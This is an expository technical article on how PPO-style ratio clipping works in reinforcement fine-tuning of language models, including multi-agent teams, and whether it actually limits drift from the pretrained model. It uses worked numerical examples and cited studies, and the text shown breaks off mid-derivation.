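# Clipped policy updates and the preservation of pretrained abilities in multi-agent fine-tuning of language models

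## What does it mean for a language model to drift during fine-tuning?

Multi-agent reinforcement fine-tuning trains several language models, or one language model in several roles, to work as a team. The team attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the result, and an optimizer adjusts the models to make highly rated outputs more likely. These adjustments can damage abilities the models already have, such as writing fluent English, answering questions and solving some algebra. Most training of this kind uses clipping, a technique from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Clipping removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set proportion while the optimizer works through one batch of text. Researchers often credit it with keeping models close to their pretrained state and so preserving their earlier abilities.

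To judge whether clipping earns that credit, one has to know which distance it limits, because fine-tuning involves more than one.

### The model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training (the training that follows pretraining) that the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far, and produces a whole text by repeating this step. The probability of a complete message is the product of its tokens' probabilities (RLHF Book, *Definitions*), so a two-token message whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has probability 0.2.

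In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a "policy". Lambert, in *Training Overview*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token or, if each message is treated as a single action, the next complete message.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* describes reinforcement fine-tuning as a loop. The model generates answers to a batch of prompts, and a scorer rates them. The scorer may be a second model that predicts human preferences, or a program that checks whether the answer is right. The optimizer then takes gradient steps, which are small changes to the model's weights that make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. Whether an answer counts as better depends on its advantage, which in the simplest version of the calculation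 is its score minus the average score for the same prompt. For example, if the model answers a maths question four times and gets it right once, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. The right answer then has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. After the update, the model generates a fresh batch and the loop repeats, often thousands of times.

A language model enters this loop with many abilities it could lose, whereas a robot controller typically starts with random weights and has none. *MARFT* (Liao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a framework of the same name for multi-agent reinforcement fine-tuning, lists the need to maintain the model's original capabilities among the differences between fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no such constraint.

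### Current, old and reference policy

Suppose a model's next token can only be "yes" or "no". Before reinforcement learning, it gave each a probability of 0.50. The scorer gives "yes" higher scores, and after four batches the probability of "yes" is 0.80. The model then generates a fifth batch, and the gradient steps on that batch raise the probability to 0.84. There are now three policies: the model before reinforcement learning, the model that generated the fifth batch, and the model after those gradient steps.

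| Policy | What it is | "yes" | "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The model before reinforcement learning began; it stays fixed unless someone resets it | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Old | The frozen copy that generated the current batch; a new copy replaces it at each new batch | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Current | The model after the latest gradient step | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The old policy matters because engineers often take several gradient steps on one batch; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. The probability ratio corrects for this mismatch. It is the current policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the old policy's probability for the same token. The two policies are identical at the start of each batch, so the ratio is 1. In the example, it has changed to 0.84/0.80 = 1.05 for "yes"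 and 0.16/0.20 = 0.80 for "no".

Clipping acts on this ratio. The clip range, ε, is how far the ratio may move from 1 before the training objective stops rewarding further movement. With ε = 0.2, "yes" is well inside the range and "no" is exactly at its edge. Neither ratio uses the reference probability of 0.50. Dividing by it instead would give "yes" a ratio of 1.68, which is outside the range.

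The policies are easy to confuse because some popular objectives contain all three. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a close relative of PPO that Liao and colleagues write out in full, has a clipped ratio between the current and old policies and a separate penalty on the divergence between the current and reference policies. A reader can easily attribute the effects of one restraint to the other. Practitioners treat them as separate problems. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, reports that the 2026 training recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models, have no penalty tied to a reference policy, but both still restrain movement away from the policy that generated the text.

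In this literature, "pretrained abilities" loosely means everything the model could do before reinforcement learning. The reference policy is usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions. Liao and colleagues, for example, start from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

### Putting a number on the distance

Total variation is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into another:

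$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The total variation distance between the reference and the current policy is ½ × (0.34 + 0.34) = 0.34. Moving 34 percentage points of probability from "yes" back to "no" would restore the original model's probabilities at this point in the text.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities through logarithms:

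$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With the current policy as P and the reference as Q, the KL divergence is 0.84 × ln(0.84/0.50) + 0.16 × ln(0.16/0.50) ≈ 0.253. In *Q&A 2*, Lambert interprets KL in information-theoretic terms as the extra code length needed to encode data from P with a code built for Q. It is zero when the two distributions match. The three pairs of policies in the example compare as follows.

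| P and Q | Total variation | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and old | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Old and reference | 0.30 | 0.193 | 0.223 |
| Current and reference | 0.34 | 0.253 | 0.310 |

The order of the two distributions changes the KL divergence, and the difference can be large. KL(current‖reference) averages over what the current policy produces, so a token that the policy has almost abandoned barely counts. The same token counts heavily in KL(reference‖current), which averages over what the reference policy produces. If training pushes "yes" from 0.5 to 0.99, the value is about 0.64 with the current policy first and about 1.61 with the reference first. As "yes" approaches certainty, the former levels off near 0.69 while the latter grows without limit. This matters for lost behaviour because the usual penalty in reinforcement fine-tuning puts the current policy first.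 Lambert describes that penalty as acting on probability that the policy places where the reference would not.

People in the field say "KL distance", but Lambert concedes to a reader that the term is wrong, partly because KL violates the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance through a third. In the table, the KL (later policy first) is 0.193 between the reference and the old policy, and 0.005 between the old policy and the current one. These add up to 0.198, yet the KL between the current policy and the reference is 0.253. The sum of the KLs of separate updates is therefore not an upper bound on the total KL. Total variation does obey the inequality, and here the distances for the two steps, 0.30 and 0.04, add up to exactly the direct distance of 0.34.

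A real model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens and produces a new distribution over them at every position of every text. Practitioners therefore estimate KL by sampling text from the current policy, scoring the same tokens under both the policy and the reference model, and averaging the difference in log-probability. The estimate depends on the prompts used, since a model can be close to its reference on maths questions but far from it on medical ones.

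### Drift and forgetting

From here on, drift means the distance between the current policy and the reference policy, and forgetting means a measured loss of ability on tasks outside the new training. Computing drift doesn't require knowing whether the model's answers are correct, but measuring forgetting requires running the same test before and after training.

Large changes in a model's outputs often accompany a loss of ability, and the field's vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. Lambert, in *Regularization*, warns that training can change a model too much relative to its reference, and uses "over-optimization" for the case where learning too much from one reward lowers performance outside the training distribution. But a model that learns to begin every answer with the word "Solution" has moved nearly all its probability at that position and may not have lost any ability. A small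 average change can also remove an important behavior. A long refusal of a dangerous request can depend on one early token, and a shift there would remove the refusal while barely affecting an average over thousands of tokens.

As an example of severe forgetting, Lambert cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) on visual navigation. They trained a model to give directions in absolute terms (north, east) and tested it with relative ones (left, right). Its accuracy on relative directions was 80.8% before this training. Training it to imitate example answers reduced that to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. The imitation-trained model had clearly lost an ability, but the test was a close variant of the trained task, so the result is weak evidence about more distant skills.

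A team of agents trained to solve maths problems still needs its other abilities. The agents have to follow instructions and understand questions phrased in unfamiliar ways. Their messages also have to be readable so that people can check the work. Liao and colleagues caution that steering a model towards whatever has the highest estimated value can lead it to produce high-reward tokens that people cannot understand. They argue from language ability and readability, but trained safety behaviour also needs to be preserved. A model's habit of refusing to help with, say, a weapon comes from earlier training, and a scorer that checks only maths answers does not reward the model for keeping it.

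### A reasoner and an actor

The smallest team has two agents, a reasoner and an actor. The reasoner receives a question and writes a plan. The actor receives the question and the plan and produces the final answer, which the scorer rates. Liao and colleagues' two-agent team has the same structure, with agents named Planner and Solver, and their larger teams add a Verifier and a Reflector.

Both agents can be the same model with different instructions. If they share all their trainable weights, an update meant to improve the reasoner also changes the actor. Liao and colleagues note that updates for the two roles can move the weights in opposite directions. Alternatively, each agent may have its own adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen base model. Each agent then has its own current and old policies, but both still have the same base model as their reference.

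Unlike two models in separate training runs, the reasoner and actor are linked because the reasoner's output is part of the actor's state. Training the reasoner alone therefore changes the actor's inputs, even though the actor's weights stay fixed. The team's score also doesn't depend on the reasoner's style, so a private shorthand that leads the actor to the right answer scores as well as clear English. The agents' messages can therefore change during training, and researchers call this change language drift.

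### The claim

Liao and colleagues write that their framework "preserves pretrained utilities by applying clipping, preventing excessive policy drift." "Utilities" is their heading for the abilities of a language model as opposed to a conventional game-playing agent, and in their comparison table they describe it as agentic skill "with original language ability".

The sentence has no citation or derivation, which is a little surprising because the paper rightly repeats several times that clipped PPO carries no unconditional guarantee of steady improvement. It also doesn't specify which kind of drift it means. Elsewhere, Liao and colleagues call for limiting how far training moves a model from its reference policy, reasoning that the reference has the earlier abilities. Only drift from the reference would connect clipping to preservation, but their objective clips the ratio to the old policy.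 The argument from clipping that ratio to preserving abilities has three steps, which researchers can test separately.

The claim that clipping limits each update is about the current and old policies within a single batch. We can test it by running the gradient steps and then measuring how far the current policy has moved, including on tokens that were not in the batch. The clipped objective stops rewarding movement past a certain point, but the policy can still move further.

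The claim that limited updates keep the model near its start compares the model with the reference policy over a whole run. In the running example, the probability of "yes" could rise from 0.50 to 0.84 in five batches even if every update stayed within the clip range. Researchers would need to measure whether real runs drift like this or settle down, preferably in runs without a separate penalty on distance from the reference, which would obscure the effect of clipping.

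To test whether staying near the base model preserves its abilities, researchers need to measure skill, readability and safety behaviour before and after training and compare the results with the measured drift. Good scores after training would not show that clipping preserved these abilities, since something else may have done so. For instance, the adapters that Liao and colleagues train have only about 2% as many parameters as the base model, and that restriction might preserve some abilities by itself. A fair test would hold the adapters, the data and the length of training fixed and vary only the clipping.

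## How does clipping the probability ratio work?

PPO's clipped objective is a modified version of a simpler one, which uses the probability ratio but sets no limit on it.

### The surrogate objective

Suppose the actor has read the reasoner's plan and must choose between two tokens, "multiply" and "divide". The old policy gives "multiply" a probability of 0.30 and "divide" 0.70. "Multiply" always leads to the right answer, which scores 1, and "divide" always leads to a wrong answer, which scores 0. The average score is 0.30, so "multiply" has an advantage of +0.70 and "divide" has −0.30.

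Now the optimizer raises "multiply" to 0.36. The direct way to find out how much better the new policy is would be to generate fresh answers and score them, but generation is slow. Importance weighting reuses the old answers and counts each one in proportion to its probability ratio. An old sample of "multiply" counts 0.36/0.30 = 1.2 times, and an old sample of "divide" counts 0.64/0.70 ≈ 0.914 times. The weighted average of the advantages is

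$$0.30 \times 1.2 \times 0.70 + 0.70 \times 0.914 \times (-0.30) \approx 0.06$$

which is exactly the true improvement, from 0.30 to 0.36. Researchers call this weighted average a surrogate objective, because the optimizer maximizes it in place of the real expected score:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[r_t(\theta)\,A_t\big],\qquad r_t(\theta)=\pi_\theta(a_t\,|\,s_t)\,\big/\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\,|\,s_t)$$

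Here θ is the model's weights, $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ is the token sampled next and $A_t$ is that token's advantage. The average is over text generated by the old policy.

The estimate is exact for one token but not for a longer text, because changing an early token changes what the model writes next. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) derive the surrogate in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* with a deliberate simplification. They keep the old policy's frequency of reaching each state, although the new policy reaches states with different frequencies. The surrogate and the real objective have the same value and slope at the old policy. A small enough step that improves one therefore improves the other, but this doesn't establish how small the step has to be.

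*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact expression for the error in language models. The surrogate adds up the changes in the ratios of an answer's tokens, whereas the true effect depends on the product of the ratios. If an answer scores 1 only when two consecutive tokens are both right, and each right token had an old probability of 0.30, the old success rate is 0.09.

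| First token, new probability | Second token, new probability | True change in success rate | Change according to the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.36 | +0.040 | +0.036 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.270 | +0.180 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 | +0.045 |

The surrogate is nearly right for the small change and a third too low for the large one. When one token's probability doubles and the other's halves, the surrogate shows a gain that doesn't exist. Longer answers make the error worse, and in one of Qi and colleagues' bounds the worst-case error grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. Keeping that error below 0.1 for a 1,000-token answer scored 0 or 1 would require that no next-token distribution change by more than about 0.0002 in total variation.

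### From a KL limit to a clip

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the method in the 2015 paper, limits the step directly. Schulman and colleagues proved that the real score is at least the surrogate minus a penalty, which is proportional to the largest KL divergence at any state, with the old policy first. Steps that respected this penalty in full would have been very small. They therefore replaced it with a fixed limit δ and, since a separate limit for every state was impractical, applied it to the average:

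$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[r_t A_t]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t))\big]\le\delta$$

The policies that satisfy the limit make up the trust region. Enforcing the limit is hard for a large model because it requires second-order information, meaning how the gradient changes as the weights change.

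Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removed the constraint and built the restraint into the objective, where ordinary gradient steps can handle it:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

With ε = 0.2, the clip function leaves a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 unchanged and replaces any other ratio with the nearer limit. Outside that range the clipped term is constant, so its gradient is zero. The objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so clipping can lower the estimate but never raise it.

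"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (2017) compares several objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the average score was −0.39, because one task went far worse than random. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best KL penalty scored 0.74. This is good evidence that clipping stabilizes learning, but it can't be evidence that clipping preserves earlier abilities, because the policies were small networks that started from random weights and had none.

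PPO usually measures advantages against the predictions of a second network, the value model, which for a language model is often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), replaced the value model with a comparison inside a group. The old policy writes G answers to the same question, and answer i, with reward $R_i$, gets the advantage

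$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

In the earlier example with one right answer in four, the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing by it changes the right answer's advantage from +0.75 to +1.73 and each wrong one's from −0.25 to −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The full objective, with $|o_i|$ for the number of tokens in answer i, is

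$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

The clip is the same as in PPO. The last term is the reference penalty, with β as its weight.

### The four cases

In the earlier example, "multiply" had an old probability of 0.30. With ε = 0.2, its ratio is in range while its current probability is between 0.24 and 0.36, so clipping has no effect. Outside that range, the outcome depends on the sign of the advantage, which is set to +1 or −1 here to keep the arithmetic simple.

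| Advantage | Current probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Zero |
| +1 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.39 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the probability |
| −1 | 0.21 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Zero |

The gradient vanishes when a good token has already become much more likely, or a bad one much less likely. When a token has moved the wrong way, the gradient still flows and corrects it. This can happen because all tokens depend on the same weights, so a step that improves one answer can make a good token in another answer less likely. Taking the minimum preserves the correction. Without it, a good token whose ratio had fallen to 0.21 would be on the flat part of the clipped term and would not be corrected.

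Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, write the gradient for one token as a product:

$$\nabla_\theta L_t = M_t\cdot A_t\cdot r_t\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

$M_t$ is 0 in the two cases with no gradient and 1 everywhere else. The rest of the expression is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by the ratio. For a bad token that has become more likely, the ratio can keep growing until the token's probability reaches 1, so a single rare token can produce a very large correction. Lambert notes that verl, an open-source training library, therefore adds a second clip at a ratio of 3 by default.

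### No pull back towards the old policy

A zero gradient stops pushing the policy away but doesn't bring it back. Suppose the optimizer takes several gradient steps on one batch, in which 30% of the samples are "multiply", with their original advantage of +0.70, and 70% are "divide", with their original advantage of −0.30. So that the calculation can be done by hand, suppose also that the model has a single weight, the log-odds of "multiply", and that the learning rate is 0.5.

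| Gradient steps taken | Probability of "multiply" | Ratio | Clip active for "multiply" on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 1.00 | No |
| 1 | 0.323 | 1.08 | No |
| 2 | 0.347 | 1.16 | No |
| 3 | 0.373 | 1.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.381 | 1.27 | Yes |

The third step raises the probability of "multiply" past 0.36, the edge of its clipping range, because its ratio was still in range when the optimizer computed the gradient. Clipping then removes the "multiply" samples from the gradient, but the probability keeps rising because the optimizer continues to lower "divide", which has a negative advantage and a ratio of about 0.90, still in range. With only two tokens, lowering "divide" raises "multiply". The rise ends when "divide" also leaves its range, with "multiply" at about 0.44.

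Unlike clipping, a KL penalty adds a term that pulls the policy back towards the old one. If the objective were the unclipped surrogate minus five times the KL divergence (old policy first), the best probability for "multiply" would be about 0.345, and a policy that had reached 0.39 would get a gradient back towards that value. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that clipping sets no hard bound on the update, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that the clipped objective doesn't define a formal trust region, although people often call it one.

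### Clipping depends on how often the old policy changes

Every ratio returns to 1 when a new batch begins, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step. The loop below marks where this happens.

```
reference = copy(model)                     # once, before training
for each batch of prompts:
    old     = copy(model)                   # OLD POLICY REFRESHED HERE
    answers = generate(old, prompts)
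    A       = advantages(score(answers))
    logp_old = logprob(old, answers)        # fixed for this batch

    for k = 1 to K:                         # K gradient steps
        r = exp(logprob(model, answers) - logp_old)   # all 1 when k = 1
        objective = mean(min(r * A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) * A))
        model = gradient_step(model, objective)
```

The clip range is measured from the model's probabilities at the start of each batch. If the optimizer had used a fresh batch for each of its four steps, clipping would never have become active, and the probability of "multiply" would have reached 0.401 instead of 0.381.

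Clipping was first used in training that reused data much more heavily than language-model training does. In the 2017 robotics experiments, the optimizer made ten passes over 2,048 timesteps in minibatches of 64, which is 320 gradient steps before the old policy changed. Language-model training usually takes one to four. It often uses each answer only once, because engineers split the batch into minibatches and take one step on each. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, reports four minibatches per batch. The ratios in the second minibatch then differ from 1 only because the step on the first minibatch changed the shared weights.

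*DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, is the extreme case. Its main experiment used a single update after each round of generation, so every ratio was 1 and the clip had no effect. Clipping therefore did not keep the run stable, though the run did have a small learning rate and a penalty on drift from the reference model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the link between data reuse and clipping. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without a reference penalty on Countdown, a task in which the model uses basic arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. With two updates per batch, ordinary GRPO was stable, but removing the clip made training unstable, so clipping can matter even when only the second update can trigger it. Dropping the factor $r_t$ from the gradient while keeping the clip made almost no difference. With one update per batch, the score rose at first and then collapsed,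 and the policy ended up far from the reference. Adding a small penalty on that distance didn't prevent the collapse.

Training without an active clip may not always fail. Zhang and colleagues saw no visible harm within 300 steps when they removed the clip from a GRPO variant that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, and they attribute this to the variant's smaller updates. The single-update collapse was seen in one small model on one narrow task, and only in longer runs.

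### The forms in use in 2026

TRPO now matters mainly as the theory behind later methods. GRPO and its relatives have largely replaced the original PPO with its value model, but the clip is still used. Qi and colleagues still call PPO the de facto standard for language models, but they count GRPO as a form of it. In multi-agent work, *Co-RL* (2026) uses the GRPO objective with a separate old policy for each agent. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also builds on GRPO and adds a rule that drops whole answers with negative advantages once the current policy has diverged too far from the old one.

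Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which its developers used for the Qwen3 models, applies the same minimum and clip to one ratio per answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. This average moves much less than a single token's ratio, so the clipping range has to be tiny. Lambert lists default limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004. At the upper limit, a whole 1,000-token answer is about 1.5 times as likely as it was under the old policy.

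Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO) has "clipped" in its name but does something quite different:

$$\nabla_\theta L_t=\mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\cdot A_t\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

CISPO caps the ratio and uses it as a weight, so a token outside the range still gets a gradient. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced it after finding that PPO's clip removed some useful tokens from every step after the first. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) continues to use it, and so does *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues that found CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms. Qi and colleagues object that it ignores the trust region completely. Their objection is reasonable, because CISPO still pushes up a good token that has already tripled in probability.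 Readers therefore can't tell whether anything discouraged large policy changes just from knowing that a model was trained "with clipping".

Current systems often generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a GRPO variant that handles this with a separate filter called IcePop, which drops any token whose two probabilities differ too much. The report contrasts IcePop with PPO's clip, which it describes as capping the ratio at the edge of the allowed range. PPO's clip also sets the token's gradient to zero when the ratio is above the range and the advantage is positive, or when the ratio is below the range and the advantage is negative. In practice, IcePop differs by dropping a token whatever the sign of its advantage.

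Some systems also centre the clip differently. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) includes a baseline that clips around a snapshot of the model, refreshed on a separate schedule from the copy that generates text. *GLM-5* (2026) clips around the probabilities recorded during generation, which avoids keeping old copies of the model. Lambert warns that with recorded probabilities the ratios can differ from 1 before any gradient step, so clipping may affect even the first step on a batch.

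## How well does clipping limit the change in a single update?

An update here means all the gradient steps on one batch, from one refresh of the old policy to the next. In the worked example above, "multiply" ended outside its clip range even though the clip worked as designed. Researchers first used small control tasks, such as teaching a simulated robot to walk, to study how far a policy can overshoot the clip range.

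### What a bounded ratio guarantees

In that example, other samples kept pushing the ratio outward after clipping had removed the push from "multiply". Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that a small enough step moves a clipped ratio further past the limit whenever the gradient of the whole batch points even partly in the same direction as the push that clipping removed. This condition held 25% to 45% of the time in their experiments, depending on the task. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task, although the upper limit was 1.2.

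They also proved that keeping the sampled action's ratio in range would not be enough to limit KL divergence. Suppose the actor can choose among three tokens and the batch contains only "multiply" at this position.

| Policy | "multiply" | "divide" | "add" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Current | 0.30 | 0.699 | 0.001 |

The ratio for "multiply" is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. The KL divergence (old policy first) is 0.89, and it grows without limit as the probability of "add" approaches zero. The total variation is 0.199, and lowering the probability of "add" could never raise it above 0.20, because that probability started at 0.20.

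Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, replied that the theory behind TRPO needs only a limit on total variation, which bounded ratios provide. If every ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation is at most 0.2. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *EPIC* that KL divergence (old policy first) is then also limited, to roughly ε²/2, or 0.02. This doesn't contradict the 2019 theorem, in which Wang and colleagues bounded only the ratio of the sampled action. Sun and colleagues made the stronger assumption that the ratio of every possible action is bounded in every state. The example doesn't meet that assumption, because "add" has a ratio of 0.005.

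That assumption also fails in practice. On a simulated four-legged robot, with a clip range of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell to zero over training, Sun and colleagues recorded ratios from about 0.007 to 4.48. Putting those numbers into their bound gives a limit of 3.48 on a quantity that can't exceed 1. The ratios spread further as the optimizer made more passes over the same data. Their alternative drops the clip and stops reusing a batch once the ratios' average distance from 1 passes a threshold. It did better than PPO on many control tasks.

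A policy can produce extreme ratios without moving far as a whole. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tracked the largest ratio and the average KL divergence (current policy first, in their notation) while training a simulated humanoid. PPO's largest ratio consistently broke the limit, but its average KL divergence stayed well controlled compared with the 0.07 bound they used for TRPO. A few actions with huge ratios barely affect an average over thousands of actions.

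It isn't clear that clipping is what keeps the average change under control. Engstrom and colleagues also trained a version of PPO with the same clip but without the usual extras, such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate. Its KL divergence rose throughout training, while the full version's peaked halfway through and then fell. They point out that clipping doesn't affect the first gradient step on a batch, whose size depends on the optimizer and the learning rate.

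These older results come from small networks and apply only partly to language models. Language-model training takes far fewer gradient steps per batch than the robotics experiments did, so updates have less opportunity to overshoot. But a language model samples only one token per position from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens, so nearly all the ratios in Sun and colleagues' assumption are not checked.

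### Rare and common tokens

With ε = 0.2, a token can gain or lose a fifth of its old probability before clipping acts, so the absolute change allowed is tiny for a rare token and large for a common one.

| Old probability | Current probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Effect of the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 | 0.002 | Blocks any further increase if the token was good |
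| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | None |

The common token lost 95 times as much probability as the rare one gained, and only the rare one triggered the clip. Any token with an old probability above 0.83 can rise to a probability of 1 without reaching the upper limit, since 1/0.83 is about 1.2.

Qi and colleagues trace this to what the ratio measures. Total variation at a given point in the text can be written as an average over tokens that the old policy samples:

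$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi_\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|r(a)-1|\,\big]$$

The clip compares |r − 1| with ε only for the sampled token, so it acts on a one-sample estimate of total variation, |r − 1|/2, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the 0.19 lost by the common token in the table was spread over all the other tokens in proportion to their old probabilities. Their combined probability rose from 0.01 to 0.20, so each now has a ratio of 20. In 99 samples out of 100, the old policy produces the common token and the estimate is 0.096, about half the true value. In the remaining one, the estimate is 9.5, which is 50 times too high. The estimate averages 0.19 over many samples, but the clip is applied to each token separately.

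The bias against rare tokens appears in real training runs. When Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems, the tokens that triggered the clip mostly had probabilities below 0.15 under the old policy. In a similar run on a 4-billion-parameter model, the tokens that triggered the clip included digits, mathematical symbols and words that steer an argument, such as "Wait" and "Since".

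The evidence that clipping is too lenient with common tokens is weaker. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. Without any limit on updates, training collapsed. It became stable when they blocked only the updates in which a token from a poorly scored answer had lost at least 0.5 in probability, which were no more than 0.5% of the total. This is good evidence that large cuts to likely tokens caused the collapse. But a token that loses 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so an ordinary clip at 0.8 would have blocked those updates too. Clipping misses only losses smaller than 0.2, and the experiment doesn't show that these are harmful.

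### One token, a prefix or a whole message

PPO and GRPO compute a separate ratio for each token. If every token in a 100-token message has a ratio of 1.01, all the ratios are well within the clip range, but the current policy is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the old one to write the message. Some methods therefore use the ratio for the whole message or for the prefix (the message up to and including the current token). Any of these three ratios can be close to 1 when another is far from it.

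| Token ratios in a 100-token message | Largest token ratio | Prefix ratio after 50 tokens | Whole-message ratio | Geometric mean over the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 2.70 | 1.01 |
| First 50 are 1.02, last 50 are 1/1.02 | 1.02 | 2.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First is 3, the rest are 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |

In the middle row, the current policy is 2.7 times as likely as the old one to produce the first half of the message. The whole-message ratio doesn't show this because an opposite change in the second half cancels it out.

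The prefix ratio has the stronger mathematical justification. The surrogate objective uses the old policy's frequency of reaching each state, whereas a token's prefix ratio corrects for both how often the current policy reaches the text before that token and how often it then picks the token. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that weighting by the prefix ratio gives an unbiased gradient, and Li and colleagues derive the corresponding exact formula for the change in expected score.

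The earlier two-token example shows the difference between token ratios and prefix ratios. When the tokens' probabilities moved from 0.30 each to 0.60 and 0.15, the surrogate showed a gain of 0.045, although the expected score didn't change. Making the first token more likely raises the expected score by 0.09. Making the second less likely lowers the score by 0.15 on average whenever the first is right. Token ratios weight that reduction by the first token's old probability of 0.30, so they subtract only 0.045. Prefix ratios weight it by the new probability of 0.60, so they subtract 0.09, which cancels the gain exactly.

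The drawback is that a product of hundreds of ratios can become enormous or close to zero. Practical methods take the geometric mean instead, which changes what the limit means. GSPO's default upper limit of 1.0004 would clip every row in the table except the middle one. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics olympiad problems, discards an entire answer when the geometric mean of its ratios exceeds a threshold.

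Developers haven't settled on whether to clip by token or by whole message. Among 2026 models, Li and colleagues list Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld as trained with whole-message clipping, and DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 as trained with token clipping. The choice also matters for multi-agent methods such as MARFT, which can treat an agent's whole message as one action.

### Ratios that differ from 1 before any update

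When one program generates the text and another computes the gradients, the old policy has two sets of probabilities, which differ because the programs round numbers and order additions differently. The difference is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, and the error spreads through the later layers.

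Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain which tokens this affects most. Let p be the trainer's probability for a token, and let d be the difference between the two programs' log-odds for it. The trainer's probability divided by the sampler's is then

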